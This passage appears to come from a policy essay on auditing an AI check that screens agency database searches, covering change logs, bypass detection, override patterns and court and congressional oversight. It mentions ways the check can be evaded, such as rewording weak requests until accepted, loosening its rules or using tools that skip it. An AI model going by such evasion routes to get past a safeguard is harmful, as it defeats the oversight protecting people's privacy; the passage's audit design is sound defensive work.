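Suppose an agency runs a million queries a year through an AI check, and refusals fall from 640 a week to 60. Staff may have learned to justify their searches better, someone may have loosened the rules, or staff may have moved to a tool that does not trigger the check. The weekly count can't show which of these happened.

The auditor would need a full history of changes to the check, including changes to the AI model, its instructions and the written rules. Each entry should show who made the change, who approved it and why. The auditor could then run the same old queries through the versions from before and after the fall. If the new version accepted improper searches that the old one had refused, the agency would have to explain the change.

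The auditor would look for searches that bypassed the check by comparing the check's log with the database's record of every retrieval. A retrieval with no matching check would point to a tool like the participants filter. This comparison works only if the database records all access, and the FBI's system did not record all access through the filter.

The auditor should review overrides and refusals separately. If one lawyer overrides nearly every refusal while colleagues override one in five, the auditor should read that lawyer's cases, since either the lawyer or the check may be at fault. The auditor should also sample refusals to see whether the check blocked proper searches and whether staff reworded weak requests until it accepted them.

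The agency should not choose which records the auditor sees. In 2020 the FBI told the court that it had accounted for all its Woods Files, without saying how many it had needed to rebuild. If someone outside the agency, perhaps the court, kept a copy of the logs, it would be harder for the agency to leave out that kind of information. Agencies already need the court's approval for their querying procedures, so Congress could also require them to file any change that loosens the check with the court before the change takes effect. Agencies could make urgent repairs first and notify the court afterwards.

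The inspector general could audit the check with enough technical staff, and so could a privacy board with a quorum. The court could also appoint an expert, as it already does for legal and technical advice. The auditor should report directly to the judges and the congressional committees, without first asking the agency's permission.

Some of the results could be public even when the court's rulings are not. Counts of refusals, overrides and rule changes would not have to reveal any targets, and ODNI already publishes yearly statistics on searches. The law would also need a consequence for an agency that misses the publication date. One option is to bar further changes that loosen the check until the agency publishes. This would pressure the agency without stopping lawful searches.
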